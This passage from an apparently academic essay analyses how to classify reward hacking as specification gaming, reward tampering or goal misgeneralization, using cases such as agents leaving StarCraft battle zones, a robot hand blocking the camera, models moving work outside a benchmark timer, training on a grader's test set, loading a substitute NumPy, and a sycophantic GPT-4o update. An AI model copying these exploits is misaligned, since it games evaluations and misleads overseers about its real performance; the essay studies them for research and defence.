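In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied part of this approach, the combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval, to language models in a method called MONA. They aimed to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. An agent that does not optimise for later rewards has no incentive to take those steps.

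### Fixing the reward or fixing the environment

*AI Finds A Way* sorts real cases into two categories by remedy. A flawed reward usually requires a new reward, and an under-constrained environment usually requires changes to the environment.

In one case, agents were trained to control individual army units in battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and their rewards rose as expected. When the researchers watched them play, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area they controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well on their behalf. The researchers changed that area's boundary so that the AI could no longer intervene, and *AI Finds A Way* classifies the case as an environment exploit. It would have classified the same behaviour as a reward exploit if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

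In a hide-and-seek game, the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers fenced in the playing area and also penalised agents for leaving it. The paper classifies this case as an environment exploit, but admits that the line between the categories is fuzzy and that the case could easily have been classified differently.

These cases show that the remedy view is ambiguous. It could classify a failure by the repair that researchers actually chose, which gives a definite result, but one that reflects their choice as much as the failure. It could instead classify a failure by which repairs would have worked, but then the StarCraft case belongs in both categories.

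A Minecraft experiment suggests a third possible repair, which is to change the model that reinforcement learning starts from. OpenAI researchers trained an agent first on videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining items. The agent found that it could click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear without crafting it. The agent could not use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it. The researchers could have counted only items that the agent crafted, or fixed the glitch in the inventory. The behaviour also did not occur when they started reinforcement learning from a model trained only on the opening minutes of human games.

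Different training data removed the behaviour, so the remedy view classifies it as goal misgeneralization. But the usual definition requires the feedback to have been correct, and here the agent received a reward for items it had not made. A successful change to the training data therefore doesn't show that the original feedback was correct.

### When several remedies work

Language model agents raise the same problem. Thaman compared ordinary test environments with versions that had stricter evaluation boundaries, less file access, explicit checks on each step and randomised intermediate outputs. Together, these protections reduced the share of runs with exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%. This suggests that the exploits were due to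 several weaknesses in the environment.

The models' training also made a large difference. In the same environments, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a company could reduce exploits by changing either the environment or the training.

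Making the tasks easier might also reduce exploits. When Thaman gave the models harder versions of the tasks without adding new opportunities to cheat, exploit rates rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few people would conclude that a task's difficulty is part of its reward process. Some changes, including the extreme one of switching the agent off, can reduce a failure without showing where the fault lies.

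In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Thaman's summary, models that had learned to reward hack in coding environments went on to engage in deception and sabotage in some evaluations. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three quite different ways to reduce this wider misbehaviour: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, or changing the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable. With the changed prompt, the model still learned to hack but was less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

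Each of these interventions suggests a different boundary. Preventing the hacking may mean securing the tests, which would locate the fault in the measurement channel. More varied safety training would locate it in the training data. Changing the prompt leaves the tests and the scoring rule as they were, so it would locate the fault in the instructions the model received alongside the reward, which none of the three usual names clearly covers. The new prompt doesn't remedy the hacking, but all three interventions remedy the wider misbehaviour, so the fault behind that misbehaviour still has three candidate locations.

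A defender of this principle could choose the remedy that takes the least effort and leaves the agent able to do its task. This excludes switching the agent off, and it often gives a single answer. In the coding example, changing a file permission takes almost no effort, while retraining the model may take a great deal.

But the answer can change over time. Thaman expects protections of this kind to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep improving them as models become more capable. Everitt and colleagues likewise doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely. If a newer coding agent can get around the file permission, retraining may become the easiest adequate remedy. The same edit to the tests would then count as misgeneralization instead of tampering. The easiest remedy also depends on who is looking for it. A team that runs the test server can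 lock a file but may have no access to the model's training, much as Collingwood's driver could slow down but could not resurface the road.

The same repair can be described in two ways. Suppose the company lets the agent edit its test file but grades the program with a clean copy of the original tests. One engineer could say that this protects the measurement from interference. Another could say that it changes the scoring rule, which used to reward passing the tests in the workspace and now rewards passing the original ones. The new code is the same either way, but the remedy view would classify the agent's old behaviour as tampering under the first description and gaming under the second.

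### Diagnosis before repair

Engineers also often need a diagnosis before they can find a remedy. Woodward similarly argues that people can select among the relevant causes only if they already have some idea of what those causes are. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an electronic circuit that produced a steady, oscillating signal. One circuit achieved a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The researchers found that the circuit had become a radio receiver. It was picking up signals from nearby computers, and these were steady enough over the scoring system's 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a high score. Until the researchers knew this, they had no particular reason to consider moving the computers or sampling for longer.

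This is not always an obstacle. Engineers can apply a standard set of protections and see whether cheating falls, as Thaman did, without first diagnosing every incident. Similarly, doctors sometimes learn what a drug cures before they learn how it works. On the remedy view, the success of a remedy could then count as evidence for the diagnosis.

Engineers need a way to tell whether a remedy has worked. Uesato and colleagues warn that a tampering detector can seem to have removed tampering when the agent has learned to evade the detector. They could check for this in REALab because the simulator records the true feedback. A company that locks its coding agent's test file and sees no more edits has no such record. It must compare the test score with some other measure of whether the program works, and it must already have decided which measure to trust.

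## The boundary as the modeller's choice

Two engineers can agree on all the code in the coding agent's workspace, and on what would happen if somebody changed any part of it, and still put the reward boundary in different places. Under the first four principles, some further fact could settle this disagreement, such as what the company intended or what the agent pursues. On the fifth view, no such fact exists. The engineers have chosen different frames, and each boundary is correct relative to its own frame.

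### Leaving out the logged number

Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this view for their own method. They write that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or a chance event depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Their test for a utility involves cutting a variable off from everything downstream, so the result depends on which variables the model places downstream.

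Suppose the coding agent pursues the logged number and has time to adapt to every change. In a model that runs from the commands to the log, the test labels the log, not the grader's score, as the utility.

A second modeller deletes the logged number from the model. The score is now the last variable, so the experimenters have nothing downstream of it to cut. In the real system the score still feeds the log, so the agent still adapts to changes in the grading, and the test labels the score as the utility. A third modeller deletes the score as well, and the test labels the test report as the utility. All three have experimented correctly on the same agent, but if the reward process begins just after the variable the agent pursues, each has found a different boundary.

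Which variables count as decisions also depends on what the modeller includes. If a modeller leaves out the agent's commands, the test labels the program and the test file, which the commands directly affect, as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate both effects with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Without correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility, and the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues don't regard these results as contradictory, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the models. In the full model, it is the relationship between blueprints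 and thermometers, while without the blueprint it is the overall distribution of thermometers that the factory produces.

The model that ends at the log contains everything in the smaller ones, so an opponent could argue that it is better. They could cite Kenton and colleagues, who describe a utility that exists "in reality" but is missing from the model. But the model that ends at the log is also incomplete, because the log feeds the weight update, and the update affects which model the company eventually releases. A modeller who added those variables might find that the agent had pursued the log only as a means to one of them. The example therefore doesn't show that the agent has no particular goal. It shows that an incomplete model can mislabel a goal, and that nobody can be sure of having a complete model.

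### One learner with two guarantees

Results in reinforcement learning theory can also depend on where the modeller draws the boundary. When a program learns to play a video game, engineers often shrink each screen image before the learning algorithm receives it. They can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that many algorithms behave identically under both descriptions, but that the usual mathematical analyses of them give different results.

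Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which a learner sees a context, acts and receives a reward. The two contexts, A and B, are equally likely, and the only action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner predicts rewards with a function chosen from a fixed set, which here contains only one function, and that function predicts 0.5 in both contexts. Since the learner can't tell the contexts apart, a modeller could just as well describe the problem as having one context and an action that gives 1 or 0 at random.

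A standard guarantee for such a learner is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v is the average reward the learner will earn, and v* is the best possible average, which is 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one action. ε, the learner's shortfall from the best function in its set, is 0. ε_approx is the mean squared difference between the best function in the set and the true expected reward.

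With one context, the true expected reward is 0.5 and the prediction is exact. With two contexts, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee becomes 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. No reward in the problem is below 0, so this guarantee adds no information.

| | Two contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Learner's prediction | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
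| ε_approx | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard guarantee | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boundary-invariant guarantee | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward actually earned | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Jiang's solution is a boundary-invariant analysis, which uses only quantities that stay the same wherever the modeller draws the boundary. It may refer to contexts and actions only through the predictions of the learner's functions, and may average those predictions only over data that arise naturally. It therefore tests whether the predictions are right on average, since a test in context A is impossible under the description that has no context A. In the example, the average prediction and the average reward are both 0.5, so the function counts as valid. The guarantee then compares the learner with that function instead of with the true reward in each context, which removes ε_approx from the formula and gives 0.5 under both descriptions.

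Being right on average isn't enough. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, and the learner must choose between a function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B and a function that predicts 0.6 in both. The first is right on average, but its mean squared error is 0.25 and the second's is 0.01, so a learner that minimises squared error will pick the second. Jiang therefore also requires that minimising squared error reliably leads to the valid function. With suitable changes, the analysis extends to problems with many steps.

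Some familiar quantities depend on the boundary, including the optimal policy. Jiang shows how this can cause problems when one system learns by imitating another. Suppose a game ends with the player calling the toss of a weighted coin, and earlier moves can make the coin more predictable. A player who can't see the coin should use those moves, but an expert who can see it will always call correctly and has no reason to use them. The expert's policy is optimal for an agent whose boundary includes the coin, but the other player can't learn the useful moves by imitating it. By contrast, the average reward of any fixed policy from the usual starting conditions doesn't depend on the boundary, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy.

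Jiang's line separates the agent from its environment, not the task from the reward process, but the same idea applies. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a modeller can make a reward function part of the state without changing any reward. In the coding example, engineers can measure the agent's score of 1.0, and the 0.6 it would earn with the original test file, without deciding which side of the boundary the file is on. But they need to decide that before they can report how often the agent tampers. Treating 0.6 as the intended reward also depends on the company's judgement that the original tests were fair.

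Jiang does not want researchers to abandon analyses that depend on a boundary. They make stronger assumptions, which makes the mathematics easier.

### The four parts of a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agency, which it describes as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Following an earlier definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, the paper lists four conditions: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. It argues that checking each condition requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't supply, and it calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

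The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Artificial agents have the same problem. A boundary around a learning algorithm could include a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

The second commitment concerns the source of action. A bird seems to be the source of its own wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its movement. A causal model can make this distinction precise, but only after somebody has chosen the variables. Relying on *Discovering Agents*, Abel and colleagues conclude that a model may show an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

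Attributing a goal requires a commitment because anyone can attribute a goal to anything that produces outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with all behaviour. To exclude it, they add a principle such as a preference for simple explanations.

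The fourth commitment determines which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. When a policy gives different outputs for different inputs, one observer may count every change of output as adaptation, while another may see a fixed rule because the policy always responds to the same input in the same way. The released coding agent, whose weights no longer change, is adaptive only for the first observer.

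Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", but their argument supports a weaker claim. They show that, for each condition, at least two frames can give different answers, but this doesn't show that the frames are equally good. The zero reward function fits whatever a system does, so it predicts nothing about what the system will do next, and that is a reason to reject it regardless of taste. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. They also acknowledge that they lack a rigorous definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible.

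### Choosing variables for a reason

Sutton and Barto treat the line between agent and environment as relative but not arbitrary, much as the right scale for a map depends on whether its user is walking or flying. They note that a complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. A high-level agent's decisions are then part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces. Once a designer has chosen particular states, actions and rewards, the boundary is fixed.

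In an exercise in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the line between agent and environment when somebody drives a car. The actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, turning forces on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of destination. They leave open whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one or whether it is a free choice. A reasonable answer is that it depends on the model's purpose. An engineer designing brakes would define the actions as forces on the tyres, while a route planner would define them as choices of destination.

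*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) explains how a subjective choice can lead to objective results. Halpern and Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." But once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of intervening on them. They compare the modeller to a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer may choose the model but must justify it, and the other side may attack it.

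In Halpern and Hitchcock's main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws play identical roles, so both count as causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can distinguish the actual cause from another candidate only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause.

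The same criticism applies to a model of the coding agent that leaves out the test file. Such a model can represent that the agent's commands led to ten passes, but not whether the agent programmed well or edited the tests. An engineer who used it to argue that no tampering had occurred would be relying on the test file's absence from the model.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether a causal verdict stays the same as the modeller adds variables. They expect it to change only if the new variables add a new path. In the coding example, adding a temporary copy of the test report between the report and the grader only lengthens an existing path, while adding the test file opens a second path from the commands to the score. Halpern and Hitchcock wrote that nobody had yet developed a general mathematical account of when verdicts are stable. Halpern returned to the problem in *Appropriate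 Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), which still describes the choice of variables as a powerful tool that people can abuse, and notes that a story rarely makes clear which variables to use.

There is more agreement about what makes an individual variable acceptable. Kenton and colleagues give four requirements, the last from Halpern and Hitchcock.

A variable should represent something the modeller is concerned with, either because an agent can use it or because it matters in itself.

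It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to intervene on it. Total cholesterol is a well-known example of a variable that fails this requirement. A doctor could raise it by raising either of two kinds of cholesterol, which have different effects on the heart, so the instruction "raise total cholesterol" is ambiguous. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses this example and lists Woodward among those who adopt such a constraint. "The reward process" would also fail as a single variable, because an engineer told to change it could rewrite the tests or the grading code.

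A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping. If the test file can be only "original" or "four tests rewritten", the model can't represent an agent deleting the file. Values can also be too coarse. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner with a stuck door and a sensitive burglar alarm. Any push sets off the alarm, but only a hard push opens the door, so a model of both needs separate values for no push, a normal push and a hard push. Similarly, a model that records only whether the test file changed can't distinguish an agent that edits the comments from one that rewrites the tests.

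Finally, variables should be logically independent, so that any value of one could in principle occur with any value of another. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a model with one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says hello loudly. Nobody can intervene to make her say it loudly without saying it. Similarly, a model of the coding agent shouldn't have separate variables for "edited the test file" and "rewrote four tests in the test file".

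### Six boundaries for one coding agent

All the variables in the running example can meet these requirements. Engineers can read and overwrite the program, the test file, the test report, the grader's score and the logged number, and any combination of their values could in principle occur. For simplicity, we treat the grading code and the score as a unit.

A reward boundary divides these variables into those inside the reward process and those outside it. Two rules follow from what "reward process" means. First, the commands are outside and the logged number is inside, because the process turns what the agent does into that number. Second, everything affected by a variable inside the process is also inside, since otherwise the process would lead back into the task before producing the reward. Six boundaries satisfy both rules.

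| Variables in the reward process | What the commands change directly inside it | The edit to the test file is |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | Specification gaming |
| Score, log | Nothing | Specification gaming |
| Report, score, log | Nothing | Specification gaming |
| Test file, report, score, log | The test file | Reward tampering |
| Program, report, score, log | The program | Specification gaming |
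| Program, test file, report, score, log | Both | Reward tampering |

The requirements for good variables don't rule out any of the six, because all six use the same variables. They prevent a modeller from hiding the test file or describing it too vaguely, but they don't determine which side of the boundary it belongs on.

The last two boundaries look absurd because they put the program inside the machinery that measures it. Excluding them requires the further premise that the company wants the program for its own sake and not as a way of producing scores. Four boundaries remain, and the edit is tampering under only one of them. A security team deciding which files to lock has good reason to use that one. A team looking for bugs in the grading code may prefer to start the reward process at the report, and does not need to classify the agent's edit.

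Philosophers of causation disagree about how serious a problem this kind of freedom is. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that the choice of variables is subjective and depends partly on the model's use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, treats the lack of effective constraints on variables as a defect in Woodward's account of causal explanation. Some people had hoped that this account could show why the fairly abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes better than more detailed ones. Franklin-Hall argues that, without such constraints, the account either gives no reason to prefer the abstract explanations or favours explanations that are too abstract. The reward boundary raises a comparable worry. If the theory allows six boundaries and people choose among them for outside reasons, those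 reasons, rather than the theory, determine where the reward process ends.

### A fact about the system or about the observer

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The same objection applies to reward tampering. A company that asks whether its agent tampered wants to know about the agent, and may not be satisfied with an answer that depends on how an engineer drew the diagram.

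Kagan and colleagues propose a measure based on how a system processes information. Class I systems respond to their current input without memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rules. Kagan and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient for agency.

It isn't clear that this measure avoids frames. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, what it does depends on whether the heating is already on. If the system includes the heater, it has a memory and belongs in Class II. If the heater is outside the system and its state is an input, the thermostat needs no memory and could belong in Class I. Kagan and colleagues recognise that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.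 Their classification may be objective once somebody has specified the system, but a defender of frames could say the same about agency.

Velocity is a precedent for that reply. A passenger walking forward in a train that travels at 30 metres per second might move at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. The passenger's speed is undefined until somebody chooses a frame, but after that it can be measured and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Likewise, "the agent tampered, relative to a boundary that puts the test file in the reward process" is true or false whoever says it, and an engineer can check it by looking at the file.

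The comparison has limits. At everyday speeds, physicists can convert a passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed. No known rule converts agency between frames, and it is hard to see how anyone could state one before Abel and colleagues' frames have a mathematical definition. The laws of mechanics are also the same on a steadily moving train as on the ground, so either frame can be used to reach correct conclusions, whereas some causal models of an AI system lead to false ones.

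Kenton and colleagues give an example of this, using a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" chooses the action with the best prediction. One can accurately describe this system as two agents or, in less detail, as one agent that acts to gain reward. But a diagram that keeps both parts and treats only the critic as an agent falsely suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. This difference from physics counts against the idea that any frame is acceptable, but it also means that naming a frame isn't always enough to make a verdict trustworthy.

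For the reward boundary, conversion is easy as long as the modellers use the same variables. Anyone who knows what the coding agent did can use the table's six rows to see what each boundary implies. When the modellers use different variables, conversion may work in only one direction. An engineer who has the full model of an agent that pursues the logged number can predict that removing the log from the model will make the score look like the utility. But an engineer who has only the smaller model can't recover the full one, because an agent that pursued the score for its own sake would have produced the same smaller model. Kenton and colleagues leave a general method for removing variables from such models to future work.

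## The same cases judged by each principle

The coding agent with ten tests is an invented example, so anyone can adjust its details until a principle gives a clear answer. Nobody chose the details of real incidents for that purpose, so four of them make a useful comparison: a boat in a video game, a simulated robot hand, a frontier model that had to speed up some code, and a chatbot that flattered its users.

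Several of the principles come in more than one version, so this comparison uses one version of each. Under the designer's intended model, the intended conditions are those the designers had recorded or would have agreed to before the run. Taken literally, the influence principle makes tampering impossible, so here the reward process is the scoring machinery that the agent had no permission to alter. Under the learned-goal principle, the reward process begins just after the variable the agent pursues. Under the remedies principle, the boundary depends on a repair that researchers made, proposed or could easily have made. Under the fifth principle, the modeller may use any boundary that leaves the important variables in the model.

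### A boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the CoastRunners boat that circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still outscored human players.

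One way to apply the intended-model view is to ask whether the scorer would still have rewarded the behaviour if it had perfect information about the world. If so, the rule was wrong; if not, the rule was sound but its input was misleading. This roughly applies the distinction Everitt and colleagues draw between gaming and input tampering. The CoastRunners scoring code would still have rewarded driving in circles, because it rewarded hitting targets and the boat really was hitting them. The reward process therefore begins at the score counter, and the failure is specification gaming.

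The influence view gives the same boundary and label, because the boat could choose which targets to hit but could not write to the counter.

Nobody knows whether the trained agent pursued targets, points or a certain way of turning, so the boundary is unknown on the learned-goal view. The behavior still counts as gaming, because circling served all three possible goals and training had rewarded it. It is not goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback.

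Securing the counter would have changed nothing, so the remedy has to be a different reward. In a post for DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that an agent gets on the way to its goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based bonus pays only for changes in some quantity Φ that depends on the state:

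bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Suppose Φ is the boat's distance along the course and there is no discounting (γ = 1). A boat that moves 3 units forward earns 3 and loses 3 coming back, so its total for a full circle is 0. Hitting three targets worth 1 point each gives the boat 3 points on every circle. OpenAI suggested other repairs: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. These also replace or supplement the scoring rule, so the boat was gaming its specification under the remedy view too.

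*AI Finds A Way* points out, however, that the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. Either change would repair the environment but not the measurement.

A modeller who is free to choose could disagree with all of this by treating the targets as checkpoints, like the timing mats in a marathon. The boat's behaviour would then be input tampering, because it repeatedly sets off the same three sensors without making the progress they were supposed to register. This frame is coherent but strained, because the game rewards hitting targets and doesn't use them to measure anything else.

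### A robot hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train an agent without anyone writing a reward function. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the goal. The software looks for a reward function that best explains these choices, trains the agent on it, and asks about more pairs of clips where it is least certain. About 900 answers, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

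The method worked less well for the robot hand, which learned to block the camera's view of an object instead of grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to help the raters judge depth.

The raters would presumably have rejected these clips if they had known that the hand was empty. They applied the right standard to wrong information, so on the intended-model view the reward process begins at the camera's view of the scene, and the robot tampered with the input to that process. This judgment depends on an unstated intention. A robot hand has to pass in front of the camera sometimes, and it is unlikely that anyone decided beforehand how much of the object it could hide. One could also argue that the researchers asked for behaviour that looks right to a person, and that the robot produced it. OpenAI wrote that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition",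 which fits that reading fairly well.

The influence view labels this case differently because the robot moved only its own arm, which it was free to put anywhere. It could not move the camera or change the raters' instructions. On this view, the reward process begins at the camera, and the robot gamed it through a permitted action. The intended-model view differs because its label depends on whether the arm spoiled the camera's picture, regardless of whether the robot was allowed to put it there.

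The robot's goal may have been to produce an image that looked like a grasp or to get a high output from the learned reward function. Either way, placing the hand in front of the camera was a direct means to that goal, so the behavior also counts as gaming under the learned-goal view.

Adding the white lines improved what the raters could see without changing their question or the learning method. On the remedy view, that makes the failure input tampering. But the robot was simulated, and the simulator presumably tracked every object's position, so the researchers could probably have rewarded the robot for lifting the object instead. That remedy would have rewritten the scoring rule, so the same view would also label the failure gaming. *AI Finds A Way* classifies the StarCraft agents by what the researchers changed, but it places this case among flawed rewards even though the researchers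 changed the scene.

Under the fifth principle, the modeller can start the reward process at either the camera's view or the rater's choice. Someone designing better video displays for raters would want to include the camera's view in the process.

### A model that moved the work outside the timer

The third case comes from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. While measuring how well the model could do AI research, Anthropic found two kinds of reward hack that it had not seen before in these evaluations. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview noticed a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there, so that the timed part only had to look up the result. In a forecasting task, it found the test set that the grader used and trained its forecasting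 model on it. Anthropic excluded the affected trials from the final scores, and people checked the highest-scoring trials.

The timing exploit works because the score ignores part of the running time. Write T₀ for the original running time, T_timed for the time the clock records, and T_untimed for the relevant work done outside it. Then

measured speedup = T₀ / T_timed
real speedup = T₀ / (T_timed + T_untimed)

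Suppose the original program takes 100 seconds and a genuine improvement cuts this to 50, for a speedup of 2. If the model then moves 49.9 of those seconds outside the timer, the measured speedup becomes 1,000, but the real speedup is still 2.

Mythos Preview left the timing code unchanged, and the clock correctly measured the interval between its start and stop. But the evaluators had relied on the work being done inside that interval, and they threw out the results when they learned it had been moved outside. On the intended-model view, the reward process therefore starts at the division between timed and untimed code, and the exploit is input tampering. Some of the evaluators' intention is unstated here too. They had left one function untimed and may have expected it to do some preparation, but it is hard to believe they expected it to do all the work.

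On the influence view, the exploit is gaming. The task was to rewrite the program, so the model was allowed to move the computation, and the reward process begins at the clock. The forecasting exploit is even less like tampering, because Mythos Preview read the test set but did not change it. Sutton and Barto's rule places the boundary according to what the agent controls, so learning the answers does not move it. Thaman similarly separates leakage, where agents take answers from information near a task, from tampering.

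The learned-goal view is harder to apply here than to the boat or the robot hand, because Anthropic was using these scores to assess the model, and the feedback that shaped its goal came from earlier training. If that training rewarded only real improvements, but the model learned to pursue good measurements, the exploit would be goal misgeneralization. If it rewarded similar shortcuts, the reward was already faulty, and gaming is the better label. Choosing between these labels requires knowing both the model's goal and the feedback that produced it.

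An obvious fix is to time the whole program. One engineer could describe this as protecting the clock from interference, and another as changing the rule from "make this call fast" to "make this program fast". Both would be describing the same code, as in the case where the company graded its coding agent with a clean copy of the tests.

Other models have interfered with things closer to the scoring code. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on GSO, a benchmark that asked it to speed up a copy of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The model's code made the benchmark load a different installation of NumPy and inserted optimised functions into it, so the benchmark never ran the copy it was supposed to measure. Most designers would readily call this tampering. On the influence view, the label depends on whether permission to write code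 that runs when NumPy loads included permission to choose which installation loads.

Evaluators can also avoid deciding where the reward process ends. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) uses a single definition of cheating for both exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

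METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
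| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. All three treatments require a line between cheating and legitimate work. METR draws it at the "expected evaluation constraints", which depend on what the evaluators intended. None of the treatments requires separating gaming from tampering.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

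In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

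The update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let P be the primary signal's score for a reply, U the score based on user ratings, and w the weight on user ratings:

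reward = (1 − w)P + wU

In an invented example, an honest reply has P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, and a flattering one has P = 0.4 and U = 0.9. With w at 0.1, the honest reply gets a reward of 0.77 and the flattering one 0.45. With w at 0.6, the honest reply gets 0.62 and the flattering one 0.70. The order reverses when w passes 0.5, even though the replies and the users' opinions of them are unchanged.

Whether the flattery was gaming or tampering depends on whether the users' opinions belong to the task or to the reward process. OpenAI gives grounds for both answers. It lists "do users like them" alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. That suggests that pleasing users is part of the task, and that the model gamed a badly balanced specification by flattering them. But OpenAI also says a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means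 something went wrong. That treats users' opinions as a way to detect bad replies, so flattery would be tampering because it makes those opinions less reliable.

If users had known a reply was bad advice, some would have stopped approving of it, and others might have gone on enjoying the compliment. Asking what they would have done with perfect information therefore doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but they don't show whether the company wanted approval for its own sake, and it may never have needed to decide.

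The influence view does better here, at least for the training run. The signal seems to have come from ratings that users had already given. If so, the model could not influence those users' opinions during training, and could only produce the kind of reply they had liked. Their opinions were part of the reward process, so on this view the flattery was gaming. After the release, the model was talking to people whose new ratings could feed into a later update. It could now influence their opinions through conversation, which OpenAI had good reason to allow.

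OpenAI describes the model as aiming to please the user. If its learned goal referred to the user's opinion, that opinion would belong to the task, and the reward process would begin at the thumbs-up. The model might instead have learned only a habit of agreeing. Either way, the behaviour is labelled gaming, because the training signal favoured agreeable replies.

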